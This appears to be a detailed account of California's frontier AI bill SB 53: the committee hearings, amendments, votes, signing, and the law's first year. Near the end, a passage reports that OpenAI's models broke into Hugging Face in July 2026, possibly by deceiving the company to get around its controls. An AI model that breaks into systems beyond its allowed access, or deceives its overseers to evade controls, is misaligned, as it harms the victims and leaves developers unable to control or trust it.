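Both houses of New York's legislature had just passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, and it was awaiting Governor Kathy Hochul's decision. Bennett compared it with SB 53. Both bills required a safety protocol and incident reports, but the RAISE Act gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, while SB 53 gave them 15 days. The RAISE Act also set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. SB 53 required more disclosure, including a transparency report for each model, and let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer.

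Bennett called audits arguably the most significant difference and said New York required them. Ronak Daylami of CalChamber told the committee that the version New York passed did not. She was probably right, since the analysis cites amendment A, an interim version of the New York bill, and nobody at the hearing contradicted her. If she was right, the committee no longer had its closest precedent for audits, but its main reasoning for them was unaffected.

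### The hearing

Wiener accepted the amendments at the start and told members this was "a transparency bill, not a liability bill". SB 1047 had been about safety testing and liability for harm, while SB 53 would penalize companies only for breaking the bill's rules. His first witness, Steve Newman, who helped create the program that became Google Docs, said he had never seen a technology less well understood by the people building it. He said the bill would supply information everyone lacked.

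CalChamber and TechNet, a technology trade group, opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it further. Daylami argued that a developer's size is a poor guide to how risky its models are. In its letter, the coalition cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had built a powerful model with fewer resources. Robert Boykin of TechNet worried instead that the bill would cover harmless small tools because a large company had made them.

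The bill addressed Boykin's objection reasonably well, since a developer could leave a model out of its protocol by explaining why the model could not cause a catastrophe. It addressed Daylami's less well. If the Attorney General found that smaller developers posed a substantial catastrophic risk, the office had to propose a solution to the Legislature but could not extend the bill to them. The new revenue test widened this gap. Still, many of the same groups would have fiercely resisted a bill that also covered small developers. The Chamber of Progress, another trade group, attacked the bill for a $100 million compute cost threshold that was in SB 1047 but not in SB 53.

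Both witnesses also feared that detailed disclosures would help attackers. CalChamber's letter compared publishing cybersecurity practices to a bank posting the location of its cameras online. The bill let developers make any redactions necessary to protect public safety, national security or their own cybersecurity, which covers sensitive details of this kind. CalChamber quoted the working group's advice to be careful with details of specific vulnerabilities, but the group also wrote in the same passage that secrecy alone will not make AI secure.

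Daylami objected most strongly to the audits. She said that nobody understands the technology better than its developers, and that a "cottage industry" of auditors would add cost without adding safety. But expertise does not guarantee that a developer will report its own failures, which an audit is meant to catch. Her point about the state of the auditing industry was stronger, and Bennett had conceded it by delaying the requirement until 2030. Wiener acknowledged the disagreement without trying to settle it, and said that some of the opponents' other points were open to negotiation.

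### Irwin, Dixon and Macedo

Irwin had not voted for SB 1047 on the Assembly floor because she worried that it would drive innovation out of California. She voted for SB 53 in committee but did not promise to vote for it on the floor. She wanted Wiener to spend the next two months resolving his differences with the opposition and making sure Newsom could support the result. She also complained that members had been given about a week to absorb the new bill, and that the analysis was 53 pages long, which she thought was a record. Wiener replied that he had published an outline soon after the working group reported, and that Congress was doing "literally nothing".

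Dixon, the Republican vice chair, asked whether the state was rushing. The European Union had taken years to work out rules with companies, and she worried about small firms that could raise $1 billion and do as they liked. She also asked how anyone would know that the bill worked. Wiener said the issues were well understood and the technology was moving too fast to wait, which did not really answer her last question. A disclosure law can show what companies say they are doing, but the audits that might show whether they were doing it were more than four years away.

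Macedo, also a Republican, had voted for the earlier version in the Assembly Judiciary Committee. She agreed that something needed to be done and compared AI to transport in "the horse and buggy era". She asked to join the negotiations and said she would not vote that day but looked forward to supporting the bill on the floor.

### Bauer-Kahan's argument

Companies often told Bauer-Kahan that they knew their products best and knew how to make them safe, and she used this argument to support SB 53. Under the bill, she said, they would write their own safety protocols and publish them, "and then they will have to follow them". The state would know what the companies had promised but would not tell them how to prevent a catastrophe.

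This is a better argument than the one she made for SB 1047, because it does not depend on the state knowing how to make a model safe. It also answers much of Daylami's case about expertise. Its weakness is that a company that writes its own rules can write easy ones. The bill also allowed a developer to change its protocol as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Keeping the rules strict would depend largely on public embarrassment, where other laws use a legal standard.

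She singled out the 24-hour notice as an important amendment. She said the bill dealt with risks to human life, and that companies should bring in the police or public health officials when something goes wrong. She also said that existing law protected only whistleblowers who reported illegal conduct, though a developer might create a serious danger without breaking any law. Bommasani and colleagues had made the same point with the example of a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy. SB 53 would protect an employee who reasonably believed that the company's activities posed a catastrophic risk.

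She also argued that California was no longer going first, because New York had "already passed a law". But Governor Hochul had not signed the New York bill, so it was not yet law.

Her last argument was that CalCompute would make AI safer by letting more people build it, which would increase competition. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, had told the committee that Stanford had 300 specialized AI chips and Microsoft had 1.8 million. At 10^15 operations a second per chip, Stanford would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations, and Microsoft about 15 hours. A public cluster would clearly help university researchers study large models. It is less clear that more competition would make frontier AI safer. A witness for the same sponsor had argued in 2024 that competition puts careful companies at a disadvantage, which is a reason to expect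 the opposite.

### The vote

SB 53 had seven of the eight votes it needed when Bauer-Kahan left the roll open. The final roll call published by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection shows 10 votes to 0:

- **Yes:** Bauer-Kahan, Dixon, Irwin, Lowenthal, McKinnor, Ortega, Pellerin, Petrie-Norris, Ward and Wilson.
- **Not voting:** Bryan, DeMaio, Macedo, Patterson and Wicks.

Dixon was the only Republican to vote yes. The bill history in FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) and Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025), which appeared around midday, both give the result as 9–0. A late vote probably explains the discrepancy. In the CalMatters transcript, Bauer-Kahan tells members near the end of the hearing that staff have already sent the bill on to meet a three o'clock deadline, but anyone who missed the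 vote can still add their name with the secretary.

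## SB 53: the second hearing of 11 September 2025 and the enacted law

When SB 53 left the committee in July 2025, it included independent audits, a top penalty of $10 million and public reports on the risks of models used inside companies. All three were gone when it returned to the committee in September. According to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed the bill 11–1 on 29 August. The same source shows that the Assembly amended it on 2 September and again on the floor on 5 September. Three days later the Assembly sent it back to the committee under Assembly Rule 77.2, which allows this after substantial floor amendments.

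In practice, the committee could only pass the bill as it stood or hold it back. California's constitution requires a bill to be in print for 72 hours before a house can pass it, so an amendment on 11 September would have delayed the Assembly's vote until the 14th, after the Legislature had adjourned for the year. In his new committee analysis, Bennett warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

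### What happened to the committee's amendments

Nobody amended the bill after 5 September, so the version the committee heard became law.

| Committee amendment, July 2025 | Enacted law | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Bill covers only developers with revenue above $100 million | Full duties above $500 million, lighter duties below | Changed |
| Capability thresholds in the protocol and transparency reports, and notice to the state when a model first crosses one | Thresholds in the protocol and summaries of test results in the reports, but no notice | Partly kept |
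| Disclosure of whether the developer can shut down its models | Not required | Dropped |
| 24-hour notice of imminent danger | Same deadline, now for every developer above the compute threshold | Kept and widened |
| Annual anonymous summary by the Attorney General | Separate summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports, by two offices | Changed |
| Annual independent audits from 2030 | Not required | Dropped |
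| Three tiers of penalties, from $10,000 to $10 million | Up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity | Changed |
| 30 days to fix a first minor violation | No such period | Dropped |
| Casualty figure for catastrophic risk lowered from 100 people to 50 | More than 50 people | Kept |

The law calls a safety and security protocol a "frontier AI framework" and requires one only from developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A developer with $300 million in revenue and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would have had the full set of duties under the July text, but now has only the basic ones. The committee had completely exempted a developer with the same model and $80 million in revenue, but that developer now has the basic duties too. Both must report critical safety incidents, publish a short transparency report for each model and avoid misleading statements about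 catastrophic risk.

The short report has seven items: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. Wiener described these to the committee as "basic high level safety details", but only the last two have much to do with safety. The civil penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller company that never publishes its report does not risk that fine.

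The new penalties are lower for the worst violations and potentially higher for the mildest. CalChamber complained that a paperwork error could now cost $1 million, when the July text would have capped the fine at $10,000. The $1 million is a maximum and the law ties the amount to severity, but the committee's version was clearer on this point. Even the maximum is small for the largest companies, since it is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company above the $500 million mark.

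### Other changes to the bill

The bill's definition of a critical safety incident became much narrower. The July text required a developer to report any theft of its model weights, but the enacted law requires a report only if the theft results in death or injury. This removes much of the warning a report could give, because a thief may keep the weights for months before anyone uses them to cause harm. A loss of control that only damages property also no longer counts as a critical safety incident.

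The definition of catastrophic risk also narrowed. The July text counted harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct" as well as from a single incident, while the law counts only single incidents. If a model helped with three separate attacks that each injured 20 people, the total of 60 could have passed the July threshold, but each attack would fall below the law's threshold. The law also excludes harm from information that people can find elsewhere in similar form, as the committee had done in SB 1047, and does not count a fall in a company's share value as damage.

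Developers now send incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, instead of the Attorney General. Large developers also send the office confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The July text would have made those assessments public. The office's new work may cost the state a few million dollars a year, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), an analysis for the Assembly floor.

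The Attorney General lost the power to update the definition of a large developer by regulation. The Department of Technology will instead recommend changes to the Legislature every year, so each update will need a new law. Newsom had faulted SB 1047 partly because he wanted rules that could keep pace with the technology, and his working group had also recommended ways to update the thresholds. The annual recommendations do little to address that concern, since the Legislature can ignore them.

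Contractors lost their whistleblower protection. Bennett pointed out that this excludes outside auditors and red-teamers, whom companies hire to attack their models and find weaknesses. Among employees, the law's new protections cover only those whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

The law also overrides local regulation of frontier models. The Office of Emergency Services may accept compliance with a federal standard in place of the state's incident reporting rules if that standard is at least as strict.

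### Who asked for the changes

Bennett wrote that the amendments responded to the opposition's concerns. At the hearing, Wiener said he had worked "intensively with stakeholders including the administration". Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, said the last round of amendments came from negotiations with both the governor's administration and stakeholders.

These accounts show that Newsom's office took part, but not which changes it wanted. CalChamber is an obvious candidate for the source of the audit change, since it had attacked the audits in July. The new duties for small developers probably came from elsewhere. Billen said they brought the bill closer to the working group's recommendations, and the group had warned against judging developers by their size.

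### The hearing

Wiener went through the amendments one by one, including the higher revenue threshold, the simpler disclosures and the $1 million penalty. According to the CalMatters transcript, neither he nor anyone else mentioned that the audits had been removed. In July, Bennett had called audits essential to the bill's purpose. In his September analysis, he listed their removal first among the changes and noted that they had matched the working group's emphasis on independent evaluation.

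Billen told the committee that many companies had already promised basic safety testing and transparency, and that SB 53 would be the first law to hold them to those promises. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action spoke about CalCompute, which the amendments had not changed. She said New York's equivalent, Empire AI, already had more than 200 researchers working on subjects such as climate models and cancer diagnosis. Wiener added that more than one California campus had asked to host the cluster.

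The main shift in industry was that Anthropic now supported the bill. Its letter argued that competition could push developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programs, and that a legal minimum would prevent this. It also said that Anthropic and other leading developers already did most of what the bill required. This is good evidence that large companies could afford to comply, but it also suggests that the bill would change their behavior little in the short run and would mainly make it harder for them to drop these practices later.

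CalChamber and TechNet still opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it further, though their tone had softened. Ronak Daylami of CalChamber thanked Wiener for his work and referred members to her coalition's letter. In it, the coalition repeated that a developer's size is a poor guide to risk and quoted the working group's warning that such thresholds may "inadvertently ignore key players". This objection was stronger than in July because the revenue threshold was now five times as high. But the coalition also wrote that the bill covered powerful models only if their developers had at least $500 million in revenue, overlooking the basic duties for developers below that threshold.

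The coalition also objected that companies might not know all the facts about an incident within 15 days, but the bill allowed a developer to file an amended report later.

Dixon, who asked most of the questions, asked how the state could be sure it would not stifle innovation. Wiener replied that a disaster would provoke a much harsher reaction than his bill. She then asked whether people with bad intentions would care about the law, and noted that they might work for companies below the revenue threshold. Wiener said that developers can design models to be harder to misuse, and that he did not want to place the same burden on startups as on Google or Meta. He conceded that someone could always "go rogue". When Dixon asked why the large platforms had taken no position, he said he could not speak for them.

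Patterson asked how the law would apply to companies outside California. Wiener answered that it applied to anyone doing business in the state, so it did not disadvantage local companies. That covers the major American developers but does little about a foreign group that releases a model's weights online and sells nothing in California.

Returning to Dixon's question about bad actors, Bauer-Kahan said they would not "raise their hand and tell us who they are", but employees who wanted to protect the public could come forward under the whistleblower clauses. Those clauses help with danger inside a company that has conscientious staff, but not with a malicious user elsewhere. She did not mention that contractors had lost their whistleblower protection.

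She also praised CalCompute again, calling it the part of the bill everyone should agree on, and said it would make AI more equitable. She thanked Wiener for never giving up but did not mention what the bill had lost since July. The two parts she defended, whistleblower protection and CalCompute, were the ones SB 53 had contained before the transparency rules and her committee's amendments were added.

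### The votes and the signing

The committee passed the bill 12–1. The roll call from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection records:

- **Yes:** Bauer-Kahan, Bryan, Dixon, Irwin, Lowenthal, McKinnor, Ortega, Pellerin, Petrie-Norris, Ward, Wicks and Wilson.
- **No:** Macedo.
- **Not voting:** DeMaio and Patterson.

All ten members who had voted yes in July voted yes again, and Bryan and Wicks joined them. Macedo had not voted in July but had said she looked forward to supporting the bill on the floor. She now voted against a milder version and did not speak at the hearing.

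Bauer-Kahan presented the bill on the Assembly floor the next day, and it passed 59–7, a much wider margin than SB 1047's 48–16. Irwin, who had not voted for SB 1047 on the floor, voted for SB 53, according to FastDemocracy. In July she had asked Wiener to settle his differences with the opposition and make sure Newsom could sign the bill. Wiener had since settled some of those differences and produced a bill Newsom could sign.

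The Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes 29–8 on 13 September. That was almost the same as its final 30–9 vote on SB 1047, so the much lighter bill had won over few of the senators who opposed regulating frontier developers.

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025), he wrote that it would strengthen the state's ability to monitor and respond to critical safety incidents, though the narrower definition of an incident limits that ability. The working group's leaders were more measured, saying in the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) that the law "moves us towards" their principle of "trust but verify". The audits had been removed, so most of the progress was on disclosure.

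### The law in 2026

The law has been in force since January 2026. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to send the Legislature its first summary of incidents until January 2027, and the individual reports are exempt from the public records law. The public has therefore had no official count of incidents for the law's first year.

The choice of definition could affect whether OpenAI had to report its models' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. Under the committee's text, OpenAI would have had to report it as a loss of control if it damaged property, including intangible property. Under the enacted law, a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. OpenAI might still have had to report the break-in if the models had deceived the company to get around its controls and materially increased catastrophic risk, but that is much harder to establish than damage.

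California sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November 2026, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. That allegation does not by itself describe a violation of SB 53, which sets no minimum standard for safeguards. To win a penalty under SB 53, the Attorney General would have to prove a specific violation, such as that OpenAI broke its own protocol, misled the public or failed to file a required report.

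Illinois has since adopted the audit requirement that California dropped. A law signed in July 2026 makes Illinois the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028, two years before the committee's date. Most large developers offer their models in both states, so they will probably need auditors by then anyway.
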